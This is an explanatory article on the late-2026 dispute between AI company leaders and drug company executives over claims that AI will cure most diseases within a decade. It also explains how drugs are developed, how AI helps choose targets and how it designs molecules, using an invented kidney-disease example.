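# What drug company executives say AI does in drug research (November 2026)

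## What the executives said, and how a drug is made

Drug companies use artificial intelligence (AI) at many points in the search for new medicines, from sorting genetic data to drafting reports on trials. In the autumn of 2026 a public dispute broke out over how much AI can do. The heads of some AI companies predicted cures for most diseases within five to ten years. Several heads of drug companies, which must test a medicine in people before they can sell it, answered that the biology and the testing would take much longer.

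The *Wall Street Journal* gathered some of these answers in a report in early November. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of the British-Swedish drugmaker AstraZeneca, gave the mildest. According to 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report dated 5 November, Soriot said that disease and biology are complicated and that it may be premature to say AI will cure cancer. Soriot accepts that AI helps researchers choose what a drug should act on and identify suitable patients, but rejects the claim that AI will cure disease on its own.

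Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, had made much the same argument in June. According to Potter (2026) in *AstraZeneca CEO*, Soriot said AI's value lay in higher productivity, with lower costs and better odds in trials. That is a large claim for a company that runs many trials at once, but a much more modest one than saying AI will end cancer.

### How the dispute unfolded

The forecast under attack comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The central prediction of his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was that AI would let biologists fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that those years would count from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which Amodei meant systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields. The essay also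 set different goals for different diseases. For cancer, Amodei thought deaths and new cases could fall by 95 percent or more.

By the summer of 2026, Amodei was counting from the present, writing in a post that, with help from AI, cures for most human diseases could come in five to ten years. The News International covered the post on 28 August in *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). Amodei repeated the forecast on 23 September while sharing news of a discovery in which Claude had taken part, a molecular machine that may represent a new way of editing genes, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). The forecast still had a condition, though a different one. *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 界面新闻, reported Amodei's view that the goal sounds hard to reach but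 may be possible if researchers apply AI at every step of biomedical research and development.

The executives in the Journal's report were answering this September statement. Jeff Leiden is executive chairman and former chief executive of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, an American company best known for its cystic fibrosis drugs. He called such projections "complete BS", as Shrivastav reported in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease*, and pointed to a test in which about 50 AI companies had failed to find Vertex a usable drug. A machine-written item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), identifies Amodei's September forecast as the one Leiden was dismissing. George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer of the American biotechnology company Regeneron, said that AI would not cut 15 years of work to 5.

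Within days Amodei repeated the claim in stronger words. On 10 November Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors ahead of its stock market listing, and it released a video as part of that effort. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) transcribes the passage that drew criticism, in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The next sentence it quotes begins "if we do this right", but that condition applies to an "age of miracles" in general, not to the date. Anthropic's seven founders had been more careful in their letter to investors, where they wrote of AI "potentially curing" a similar list of diseases and bringing cures "within reach".

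Eric Topol, an American cardiologist who writes often and optimistically about AI in medicine, called the aim impossible that same day. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, also called it impossible. David Ricks, chairman and chief executive of the American drugmaker Eli Lilly, responded on the social network X on 11 November. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post. Ricks wrote that such cures would be amazing but were "not likely". He gave two reasons. Most of biology remains unmapped, and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that determines how long the whole job takes. He was excited about AI in the industry and expected progress to be "steady and incremental". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, had looked for objections, so the ones he collected are not a representative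 sample of medical opinion, but they do show that some people who like the technology objected.

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, gave his view in the *Financial Times* on 23 November. According to *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, he argued that AI can speed up drug development, but that shortening it from 12 years to 8 could itself take a decade. He estimates that science understands about 5 percent of human biology. He also sits on Anthropic's board, as the Israeli journalist קאהאן (2026) noted in *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, so the two camps are less separate than they looked in the headlines. Chris Boshoff, chief scientific officer of the American drugmaker Pfizer, followed in early December. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, quoted him as saying that AI was "creeping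 into everything we are doing every day" and that "This isn't solved in a day by AI."

Drug company executives had expressed similar views earlier in the year. In January a research chief at Novartis said that AI might take five years off the discovery of a drug but could not bypass safety trials in people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*). In March Fortune's *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026) reported Ricks's opinion that AI was not especially good at problems in biology or chemistry; his November post was, if anything, more positive about AI.

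Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and its sister company for drug design, Isomorphic Labs, has made comparable predictions in more tentative language. The best known come from an April 2025 interview on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI "could maybe" cut the time to months or even weeks. He also said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with its help. When the interviewer asked whether this meant the end of disease, Hassabis said he thought that was "within reach", and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." The phrase "end of disease", which the press often attaches to Hassabis, came from the interviewer.

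These differences in wording matter for judging the replies. Saying that AI could cure most disease in ten years means that nothing known rules it out, while saying that it will is a forecast that events can prove wrong. Amodei's September statement was the weaker claim and the November video contained the stronger one, although EconoTimes went back to "could" in its headline about the video. Ricks's reply, "not likely", disputes the forecast but not the possibility. Topol and Lauterbach denied the possibility too, so they have to show that some step in making a drug cannot go much faster, whatever the software. Following one drug through the whole process helps show which step that might be.

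### From target to approved drug

Suppose a company wants to treat an inherited kidney disease in which scar tissue slowly replaces healthy tissue until the patient needs dialysis or a transplant. The disease, the protein and the numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the usual order.

Researchers first look for a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. They compare the genes of many people and notice that those who inherit a weak version of one gene rarely develop scars, even in affected families. The gene carries the instructions for a protein, here called K1, that prompts kidney cells to lay down scar tissue. A drug that blocks K1 might therefore slow the disease. It might also fail, for reasons researchers cannot rule out from the genetic data. People with the weak gene have had little K1 activity since before birth, whereas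 a fifty-year-old patient would start treatment with half the kidney already scarred. Other proteins may take over when K1 stops working. The body may also need K1 elsewhere, for instance to heal wounds. Researchers can test some of these concerns in cells and mice, but to learn whether blocking K1 helps patients, they have to give patients something that blocks it.

Chemists now need a compound that blocks K1. They set up a laboratory test that glows when K1 is active and try a few hundred thousand compounds on it, looking for any that dim the glow. Most of the compounds that do are poor drugs because they bind K1 weakly, stick to a dozen other proteins as well, or break down in the liver within minutes. So the chemists alter them a few atoms at a time, testing each new version. Fixing one fault often causes another, since a change that makes a molecule bind K1 more tightly may also stop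 it dissolving. After several hundred versions they have compound 212, which blocks K1 at a low dose, leaves most other proteins alone and stays in the blood long enough to be taken as one tablet a day. The company makes it a candidate, a molecule it judges good enough to test in people.

Before people take compound 212, it goes through preclinical work, which is testing in the laboratory and in animals. Toxicologists give it to two animal species, usually a rodent and a larger animal, and raise the dose until harm appears, so that human trials can start far below that dose. Other researchers check whether it reduces scarring in mice. Animals are still necessary because a dish of cells does not contain a liver, a heart and an immune system acting on one another. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes this point about cancer research. But animal results are weak evidence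 that a drug will help patients. The mice in this example develop scars over weeks, after researchers injure their kidneys, while the patients' disease takes decades. Meanwhile, engineers work out how to manufacture the compound at constant purity. The company then asks a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to begin human trials.

Phase 1 tests safety and dose. A few dozen healthy volunteers take compound 212, first in tiny amounts and then in larger ones, while doctors watch for side effects and measure how long the drug stays in the blood. Since the volunteers have healthy kidneys, the trial cannot show whether the drug treats the disease. (Phase 1 trials of cancer drugs usually enrol patients, because many of those drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people.)

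Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, here in 200 patients. The company selects them using a biomarker, a measurable sign, such as a gene variant or a protein level, that doctors use to choose patients or track a disease. It admits only patients with high levels of K1 in their urine, reasoning that they have the most to gain from blocking it. The company must also choose the endpoint, the result that the trial measures to decide whether the drug works. Patients care about kidney failure, but few of the 200 will reach it during the one-year trial, so the company uses a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for that outcome. Damaged kidneys leak protein into the urine, and compound 212 reduces the leak by a third. This result is encouraging but ambiguous, because a drug can reduce the leak by lowering the pressure inside the kidney without changing the scarring.

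Phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits patients in a large trial. The company enrols 2,000 patients, and a computer assigns half at random to compound 212 and half to a placebo, a dummy tablet. Neither patients nor doctors know who takes which. Suppose that each year 5 in 100 patients on placebo reach kidney failure, and that compound 212 prevents three in ten of those failures. After one year the company should expect about 50 failures on placebo and 35 on compound 212. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten, which is too often for a regulator. After three years the expected totals are about 143 and 101, and chance would produce that gap less than one time in a hundred. The company could get equally firm evidence in one year by enrolling 6,000 patients, if it could find that many.

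If the result holds up, the company sends its data to the regulator, whose staff check the analysis, weigh the benefits against the side effects and inspect the factory. This often takes about a year. Approval covers a specific group of patients at a specific dose. Doctors keep reporting side effects after approval, because harms that affect one patient in 10,000 rarely show up in a trial of 2,000.

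The whole process takes 10 to 12 years, according to Shrivastav, and Yancopoulos spoke of 15. People probably start counting at different points, and some leave out the years of biological research that led to the target. Human testing alone typically takes seven years, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article.

Most candidates do not finish. The term success rate has two meanings, the share of drugs entering a stage that pass it and the share entering phase 1 that eventually win approval, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Imagine 100 candidates like compound 212. If half pass phase 1, 30 percent of those pass phase 2, 60 percent of those pass phase 3 and regulators approve 90 percent of what remains, the overall rate is

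0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.08,

or 8 approved drugs. In this example no stage has a success rate below 30 percent, yet the overall rate is 8. The narrowest gate is phase 2, where patients first put the idea behind the target to the test.

An AI-discovered drug is one whose target or molecule AI largely found, but people apply the term differently. Compound 212 might be called AI-discovered because software identified K1, or because software designed the molecule after biologists had chosen K1 by hand. People also often use the term more loosely. For example, when a cancer vaccine from the American company Moderna made news in August 2026, many people in Silicon Valley presented it as a discovery made with AI. Transformer called that a huge stretch, because nearly all large-scale biomedical research uses machine learning, as the vaccine's developers had.

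### Speed, success and cure

People in the dispute conflate three claims: that AI speeds up a step in drug research, that it raises the success rate, and that it cures disease. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Claims about speed are the easiest to support, because anyone can time a step. Anthropic's founders wrote that their technology can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". Suppose that is so, and suppose also that AI designs compound 212 in six weeks where chemists would have needed two years. The patients in phase 3 still have to live through their three years. In general, if a step takes up a fraction *f* of a project that lasts *T* years, and AI makes that step *s* times faster, the project now lasts

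*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the total cannot fall below *T* × (1 − *f*). In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, Novartis chief Narasimhan estimates that AI could sharply cut the kinds of work that take up about 40 percent of development time. Most of the rest is what Narasimhan calls biological latency, the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond, which will not shrink much. With Narasimhan's estimates of 12 years for *T* and 0.4 for *f*, infinitely fast AI would still leave 7.2 years. Narasimhan expects seven or eight years, which is close to that minimum and would require nearly all the compressible work to disappear.

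Both figures in Hassabis's comparison of ten years with weeks may be true, but they don't cover the same work. The ten years match the usual figure for the whole process, including trials, while the weeks can apply only to finding and designing the molecule.

A higher success rate is worth at least as much to a drug company as speed, and working faster does not automatically raise it. If K1 is the wrong target, designing compound 212 in six weeks only makes the phase 2 trial fail sooner, which has some value because the company can then try something else. Narasimhan sees room to double the industry's success rate from 8 to 16 percent, mainly through better predictions of safety and molecules with better properties. A company would then need to put about 6 candidates into trials for each approval, instead of 12 or 13. Similarly, Boshoff wants to double the number of promising drugs that Pfizer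 can successfully test in late-stage trials. Leiden has claimed far more for Vertex. The headline of a November commentary, listed on Fortune's *Jeffrey Leiden* author page, gives the company's success rate in trials as above 70 percent, against 10 to 20 percent for the industry. Narasimhan's figure for the industry is 8 percent, so the two executives may be counting different things.

Evidence that AI raises success rates also takes much longer to collect than evidence about speed. A company can time a design step within a month, but it must wait for dozens of AI-designed candidates to complete phase 2 before it can tell whether they pass more often than others.

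A drug can be developed quickly and succeed in trials without curing the disease. Compound 212 is a success by every measure above: it passed each phase, a regulator approved it, and it prevents three in ten kidney failures. But the other seven still happen, and patients still have the disease. Many approved drugs similarly slow a disease, or control it only for as long as the patient keeps taking them. An industry could halve its timelines and double its success rate and still produce mostly drugs that don't cure.

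Making diseases "relics of the past" would take more than finding cures, because a disease can persist even when a cure exists. Since 2014 doctors have been able to cure more than nine in ten cases of hepatitis C with a few months of tablets. The World Health Organization nevertheless estimated that some 50 million people were living with the virus in 2022, most of them undiagnosed or without access to treatment.

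In his video, Amodei says "less than a decade", which means before the end of 2036, counting from November 2026. If human trials take seven years and review takes one, the drugs meant to end cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness must enter phase 1 by about the end of 2028. That would leave researchers roughly two years to find the remaining targets, design the molecules and finish the animal work.

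Amodei answered this in his 2024 essay. He argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and that drugs with large effects get through much faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines did. The kidney trial example supports his point. If compound 212 prevented nine in ten failures instead of three in ten, the company would expect 50 failures on placebo and 5 on the drug after one year. That difference would be too large to put down to chance, and the company might not need 2,000 patients to show it. A trial's length therefore depends partly on how well the drug works, and the executives who treat the seven years as fixed are assuming that future drugs will be about as good as past ones. But Amodei's argument requires drugs that work several times better than most of those now in trials, for diseases whose causes are still disputed. Faster chemistry would not produce such drugs if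 the target were wrong, and Narasimhan says choosing the target is the biggest remaining difficulty.

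## How AI helps choose drug targets

The first use of AI that Soriot accepts is in picking a drug's target, at the start of research. "You can come up with new targets," the AstraZeneca chief executive said in June, as Potter reported. Sharon Barr, who runs AstraZeneca's research on medicines outside cancer, said in an interview for *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro* (Wingrove, 2026) that choosing targets is "one of the hardest things we do across research and development." An investor at Sofinnova said in *Biotech's future is less human* (Davis and Brodwin, 2026) that drugmakers had so far used AI mostly to find biomarkers and targets.

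### From health records to a ranked list

Most searches begin with genomes linked to health records. In a genome-wide association study, researchers read people's DNA at very many points and look for variants that are more common in patients than in everyone else. These studies need many people. UK Biobank, a research collection often used for them, holds genetic and health data on half a million British adults. Rare variants are often the most informative, but each occurs in too few people for reliable statistics. Slavé Petrovski, AstraZeneca's head of genomics, explains in Sano Genetics' *Slavé Petrovski on what millions of genomes can actually teach us* that researchers therefore pool the rare variants within a gene across hundreds of thousands of genomes.

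A genome is nearly the same in every cell of the body, so it does not show where a gene matters. To find out, researchers measure RNA, the working copies a cell makes of its active genes, in individual cells. Some also turn genes up or down with the editing tool CRISPR and record what changes. The American company Algen Biotechnologies trains its models on such experiments, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AstraZeneca signs $555 million AI deal with Algen for CRISPR therapies* (2025). AstraZeneca will have exclusive rights to any treatments for immune disorders that result from their deal, according to Reuters' *AstraZeneca signs up to $555 million AI deal with Algen* (2025).

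Published papers are the cheapest source of evidence. A language model can search millions of them for statements that link a gene to a disease. But popular genes have more papers, whether or not they make better targets, and every competitor can read the same papers. Barr told Wingrove that by the time AstraZeneca reads about a new target in a major journal, "it is no longer novel".

A model then has to turn these data into scores for individual genes. This is difficult because most disease variants lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, in regions where several genes could be responsible. Open Targets, a partnership of research institutes and drug companies, built a machine-learning model called Locus-to-Gene to pick the most likely one. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic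 Implications*. For each gene near a variant, the model takes in the distance between them, whether the variant alters the protein, and whether it changes the gene's activity. The team trained the model on cases in which researchers already knew the responsible gene. The model gives each gene a score from 0 to 1, and the team generally accepts scores of 0.5 or more.

Combining the clues matters because single clues are unreliable. When the team relied only on whether a variant also changed a gene's activity, 65 percent of the picks were wrong. The full model's error rate was 11.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for its predecessor, and it found about two thirds of the right genes. For one variant linked to inflammatory bowel disease, it gave the gene *MST1* a score of 0.86, although two other genes lay closer, because the variant also affected *MST1*'s activity and protein level. But the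 model picks the nearest gene 81 percent of the time, and almost half of those picks have no supporting evidence from proteins or gene activity. Its error rate may also be higher in practice, because the team could test it only where the right gene was already known, while a company looking for new targets is interested in cases where it isn't.

Open Targets' *A step change in common disease genetics* describes how its public platform adds other evidence to these scores, including rare-disease genetics, existing drugs and experiments in cells and animals. For the invented kidney disease of the previous section, the top of a finished list might look like this:

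| Gene | Score | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.91 | People with a weak version rarely develop scars | Wounds may need K1 to heal |
| K2 | 0.84 | A disease variant raises its activity in the kidney | The same variant affects blood pressure |
| K3 | 0.77 | Many papers report high levels in scarred kidneys | Scarring may raise K3, not the reverse |
| K4 | 0.52 | It is the nearest gene to a disease variant | No other evidence |

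A score of 0.91 ranks the strength of the evidence that K1 plays a part in the disease, and the laboratory uses it to decide where to start. It does not mean that a drug against K1 has a 91 percent chance of working.

Researchers there silence each leading gene in human kidney cells and check whether the cells produce less scar tissue. They repeat the test in animals for the genes that pass. The California company insitro, which combines lab-grown cells with machine learning, has taken the protein IRS1 through this process for a severe liver disease. At the American Diabetes Association's 2026 meeting, insitro reported that blocking IRS1 lowered two markers of liver scarring and injury, and that it reduced liver fat in mice. Cells and mice are imperfect models of patients, but a few targets found with AI have reached tests in patients, including the target of rentosertib, an experimental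 drug for lung scarring.

### How much of the list is right

Suppose researchers start with 1,000 candidate genes, of which 5 percent, or 50, truly drive the disease. A model flags 80 percent of the true drivers and 10 percent of the rest. Its list then contains 40 true drivers and 95 false ones, so the share that is right is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30.

True drivers are about six times as common on the list as among genes picked at random. To find 40 of them, the laboratory would have to test about 800 random genes, but only 135 from the list. AstraZeneca could reasonably pay a lot for that saving. But anyone who designs a drug for a gene on the list without testing it first will be working on the wrong gene seven times in ten. The list also misses ten true drivers.

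False alarms reduce the accuracy of a model's list more than missed drivers do, because wrong genes far outnumber right ones. If a model caught every true driver but still flagged 10 percent of the other genes, only 34 percent of the genes it flagged would be true drivers. Halving the original model's false alarms, without catching any more drivers, would raise that figure to 46 percent. The share of candidates that drive the disease matters even more. If only 1 percent do, about 7 percent of the genes on the original model's list are true drivers. For a poorly understood disease, nobody knows what share of the candidates drive it.

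Laboratory tests can remove many of the false drivers from the list. If a test passes 80 percent of the true drivers and 10 percent of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 32 true drivers and 9 or 10 false ones remain, which makes the list more than three quarters correct. Since most drugs still fail in phase 2, some assumption in this calculation must be too optimistic. The tests may be less accurate than assumed, or they may repeat the model's mistakes. A gene may also drive a disease and still be a bad target.

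### Genetic support and the odds of approval

The best evidence that targets from human genetics do better comes from *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers reduced a commercial database of drug projects added since 2000 to 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease, then compared these with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. They counted a pair as having genetic support if its target gene had a known link to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs. They then compared how often pairs with and without support got from phase 1 to the market.

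Pairs of drug targets and diseases with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as pairs without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited diseases, where one faulty gene is usually enough to make a person ill. The advantage was also larger in phases 2 and 3 than in phase 1, as one would expect if genetics helps companies choose targets that play a part in the disease.

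Most drugs with genetic support still fail, because the 2.6 ratio multiplies a low success rate. About 5 percent of the pairs in trials had genetic support. If the overall success rate is 8 percent, as Novartis chief Narasimhan puts it, a ratio of 2.6 implies that about 19 in 100 supported drugs win approval, against 7 in 100 of the others. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) cites an estimate that raising the share of drugs with genetic support from 15 to 50 percent would cut direct research costs per approved drug by 22 percent, give or take 13 points. That estimate assumed that genetic support doubles the odds of success.

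These findings come from past drug projects, and Minikel and colleagues note that most of the genetic evidence appeared after the projects had begun. Few companies had started a project because of it. When they had, an average of 13 years passed between the genetic finding and the first trial, and 21 years between the finding and approval. The ratio may therefore change once companies use genetics to choose targets. They will be working through genes that earlier companies passed over, some for good reasons, such as encoding a protein that drugs cannot easily reach. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* reaches a similar conclusion about the earlier studies, but adds that they may understate the benefit because they predate better methods of analysis.

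The ratio also doesn't measure what share of the genes on a list will lead to a drug. Minikel and colleagues calculated this share for type 2 diabetes. Of 19 genes behind inherited forms of diabetes or related syndromes, 4 were targets of marketed drugs. Genome-wide studies found another 217 genes before 2020, one of which was the target of a marketed drug, and 645 after that, two of which were. Many of the newer genes have not had time to lead to a drug. Still, the share for genes from genome-wide studies is below half a percent, far less than the 30 percent in the worked example, where being right meant only that a gene drives the disease.

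Later work has mostly confirmed the ratio. With more genetic data, Tsepilov and colleagues put it at 2.76 and found genetic support for 242 approved target-disease pairs, up from 189 in the *Nature* study. But the training examples for their gene-scoring model included targets from advanced clinical trials, so its scores may partly reflect which genes already had drugs. They also found a ratio of 4.8 for targets where the genetic variant changes the protein itself and the gene is linked to between two and five areas of medicine. They chose these criteria by studying the same past drugs they used to measure the ratio, so the finding needs to be tested on new drugs.

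The kind of evidence also matters. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies*, a 2024 paper, reports an approval ratio of 2.84 for targets with a probably harmful change in the protein and 1.57 for targets supported by variants that alter the amount of a gene's product. Much of the data AI companies now collect is on gene activity, which by this measure is useful but weaker evidence.

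### Why an association is not enough

Genetics can lead fairly directly to a treatment. Variants in a gene for part of the interleukin-23 receptor affect the risk of Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation. Ustekinumab, a drug already used for psoriasis, blocks interleukin-23, which is an immune signal. *Shared etiology of Mendelian and complex disease supports drug discovery* describes how the genetic link helped extend the drug's use to Crohn's patients. In this case, a drug with a familiar safety profile already existed and blocking the signal turned out to be the right approach, but new targets seldom have all these advantages.

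An association alone does not show whether a drug should block a protein or boost it. Minikel and colleagues had to ignore this direction because most of their data did not record it. In the kidney example, people with a weak K1 gene are protected, so the drug should block K1. If the weak version caused scars instead, the company would need a drug that makes K1 work better, and chemists usually find it easier to block a protein than to improve it.

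Timing, already a worry with K1, is another problem because lacking a protein from birth is not the same as being treated late in life. This makes genetics better at ruling targets out than at proving them. Companies had tested drugs that block the enzyme chymase as treatments for heart failure and kidney disease. China Kadoorie Biobank's *Drug targets* describes a study of 100,000 people, some of whom carried variants predicted to inactivate the enzyme. Carriers had no less kidney disease or heart failure than other people. Their bodies might have adapted to the lack of chymase, but if decades without it bring no benefit, a few years of tablets probably won't either. The finding contributed to decisions about whether to take the drugs into phase 3 trials.

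Many variants change a gene's activity only in certain tissues, but a drug taken as a tablet travels through the whole body. A variant that protects the kidney by lowering K1 there is weak evidence of what happens when K1 also falls in the skin or the gut. Tsepilov and colleagues, who have the most extensive evidence on safety, found that 64 percent of the genes they connected with any disease were linked to more than one. Each doubling in the number of linked diseases raised the odds that a gene was the target in a trial stopped for safety reasons by about 30 percent. Sometimes the effects are also opposite, as with a variant of the gene *APOE* that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and lowers the risk of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A drug that imitated or reversed this variant's effect might reduce the risk of one disease while increasing the risk of the other.

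Researchers can look for such conflicts before they make a molecule. AstraZeneca runs a public website that links genes to about 17,000 traits in about 450,000 people. Academic teams use it to anticipate side effects, as in *Unveiling potential drug targets for lung squamous cell carcinoma*. Cell experiments are less helpful for this. Tsepilov and colleagues found that the genes linked to the most diseases were, if anything, less likely than others to be essential to cells in a dish.

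A drug can fail even when its target is proven. In July 2026, AstraZeneca's drug eplontersen failed its large heart trial, which surprised Wall Street analysts, according to Fidler (2026), in *AstraZeneca, Ionis drug fails big heart disease study in major setback*. Eplontersen acts on transthyretin, a blood protein that can misfold and build up in the heart. Alnylam and BridgeBio already sell drugs that act on the same protein, so better target selection could hardly have prevented the failure.

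### AstraZeneca's record

AstraZeneca began its genomics programme in 2016 with a new in-house research centre and several outside partners, listed in World Pharma Today's *AstraZeneca launches integrated genomics approach to transform drug discovery and development*. On a conference poster, AstraZeneca (2022) said it aimed to process up to two million genomes before 2026 to find drug targets and select patients for trials. The centre also applies machine learning to the health data. When researchers compare patients with people not known to have a disease, some of the comparison group have it undiagnosed, which makes genetic differences between the groups harder to detect. Garg, Karpinski and colleagues (2024), in *Disease prediction with multi-omics and biomarkers empowers case–control genetic discoveries*, used biological measurements to predict who has a disease, which improved the search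 for disease-related genes in UK Biobank.

AstraZeneca's best-known evidence predates most of this. After a run of failures, the company reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010. Cook and colleagues (2014) used that review to develop a checklist called the five Rs in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*: the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. AstraZeneca later reported that the share of its candidates that got through phase 3 had risen from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. The industry average fell from 6 to 4 percent over the same period, according to an Endpoints News article on Mene Pangalos, the research chief who led the change.

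That is an impressive change, but target choice was only part of it. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 contribution to a debate about animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca also changed its dosing models, biomarkers, patient selection and safety tests, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objected that the figures covered well-established targets and that new biology would be a better test. The improvement also came before the current generation of AI. The results support the view that companies can choose projects much better than they used to, whatever tools they use.

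An outside count is less favorable to AstraZeneca. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) compared how many drugs 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022 with how many new drugs the FDA approved. AstraZeneca tested 129 and received 17 approvals, or 13.2 percent, against an average of 14.3 percent. Eleven of the other companies did better. Both results can be true, because this count runs from phase 1 to approval and includes years before and after the reform. Two more approvals would also have closed the gap to the average.

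AstraZeneca's newest partnership for finding targets is with insitro. It covers metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), the severe liver disease for which insitro tested IRS1, and cardiomyopathies, which are diseases of the heart muscle. The deal was reported in October 2026 as worth $1.5 billion. According to Wingrove, AstraZeneca pays $40 million of that up front, less than 3 percent. The other $1.46 billion depends on the progress and sales of drugs that do not yet exist, and insitro would also receive a single-digit percentage of sales.

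Accounts differ slightly on who picks the targets. pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026) describes insitro's task as finding new ones, while Wingrove writes that insitro will study the causes of the diseases and also develop targets nominated by AstraZeneca. Either way, insitro's work ends with a drug candidate, and AstraZeneca runs and pays for the trials. The contract fits what Soriot says in public, because AstraZeneca is buying help with the early steps and owes most of the money only if the later ones go well.

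Earlier insitro deals suggest how long those early steps take. In 2019 the company agreed to look for targets in the same liver disease, then called NASH, for the American drugmaker Gilead. Goodwin's *insitro Strikes AI Drug Discovery Deal with Gilead for NASH* (2019) put the deal's value at $1 billion, including $15 million up front. insitro has since hired a chief medical officer to lead its "transition to a clinical stage company", one that tests drugs in people. Bristol Myers Squibb, another American drugmaker, signed a deal with insitro in 2020 to work on the nerve disease ALS, and selected its first new target from that work in December 2024, according to BioWorld's *Insitro Inc*. Newer models may well be faster. But to meet Amodei's date, a partnership signed in October 2026 would have to get its drugs into phase 1 in roughly half the time Bristol Myers Squibb took just to select a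 target.

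## How AI designs molecules, and why that has not been enough

Once a company has chosen a target, it needs a molecule that acts on it. Chemists tried a few hundred thousand compounds against the invented kidney protein K1, but Lichtenberg cites an estimate of 10⁶⁰ possible compounds, so even a library of a billion would contain almost none of them. Design software can instead propose compounds that nobody has made and predict how they will behave, so that chemists make only the most promising ones.

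### From a protein's shape to a new molecule

Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on their target, so designers usually start with the target's shape. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and working out that shape in the laboratory can take years. AlphaFold 2, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts it in minutes from the order of the amino acids. Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2024. But the prediction shows the protein more or less at rest, while real proteins flex, and some pockets open only when a molecule binds. It also doesn't show which molecule would fit.

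Generative models propose the molecule. The drugmaker Pfizer has one called FLOWR, which, according to *FLOWR* (2025), produces molecules up to 70 times as fast as models built on an older technique. Cremer, Le and colleagues (2025), in *FLOWR.ROOT*, describe its successor. To train such a model, researchers take known molecules in their protein pockets, scramble the atoms, and have the model learn which way each atom must move to get back. To design something new, the model starts with a random cloud of atoms in an empty pocket and shifts them in many small steps:

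*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *v* × Δ*t*

Here *x* stands for the positions of the atoms, and *v* for the direction and speed the model predicts for them, given the surrounding pocket. The model also predicts which element each atom should be and how the atoms bond. In a test on 225 proteins, 97 percent of the model's molecules passed a standard set of checks for physically plausible structure, compared with 99 percent of real molecules.

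A plausible molecule may still bind weakly, so the next step is to score it. FLOWR.ROOT predicts how strongly each molecule will act on the target, and designers can use this prediction to steer the model as it builds molecules. When the Pfizer team did so, the typical predicted strength rose by a factor of about 2.6. However, a separate, cruder scoring program rated the steered molecules almost the same as the unsteered ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from molecules whose strength FLOWR.ROOT overestimates.

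Designers can steer for several goals at once. Cremer and colleagues generated molecules meant to bind the enzyme CK2α but not a similar enzyme, CLK3. The predicted effect on CLK3 was about five times weaker than when they steered for CK2α only, while the predicted effect on CK2α was only slightly weaker. Quantum-mechanical calculations showed the same trend.

Only laboratory tests can show whether such predictions are right. Chemists make some of the top-scoring molecules and measure their effects, and the team adds the measurements to the model's training data before the next round of designs.

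### Novartis's search for a Huntington's drug

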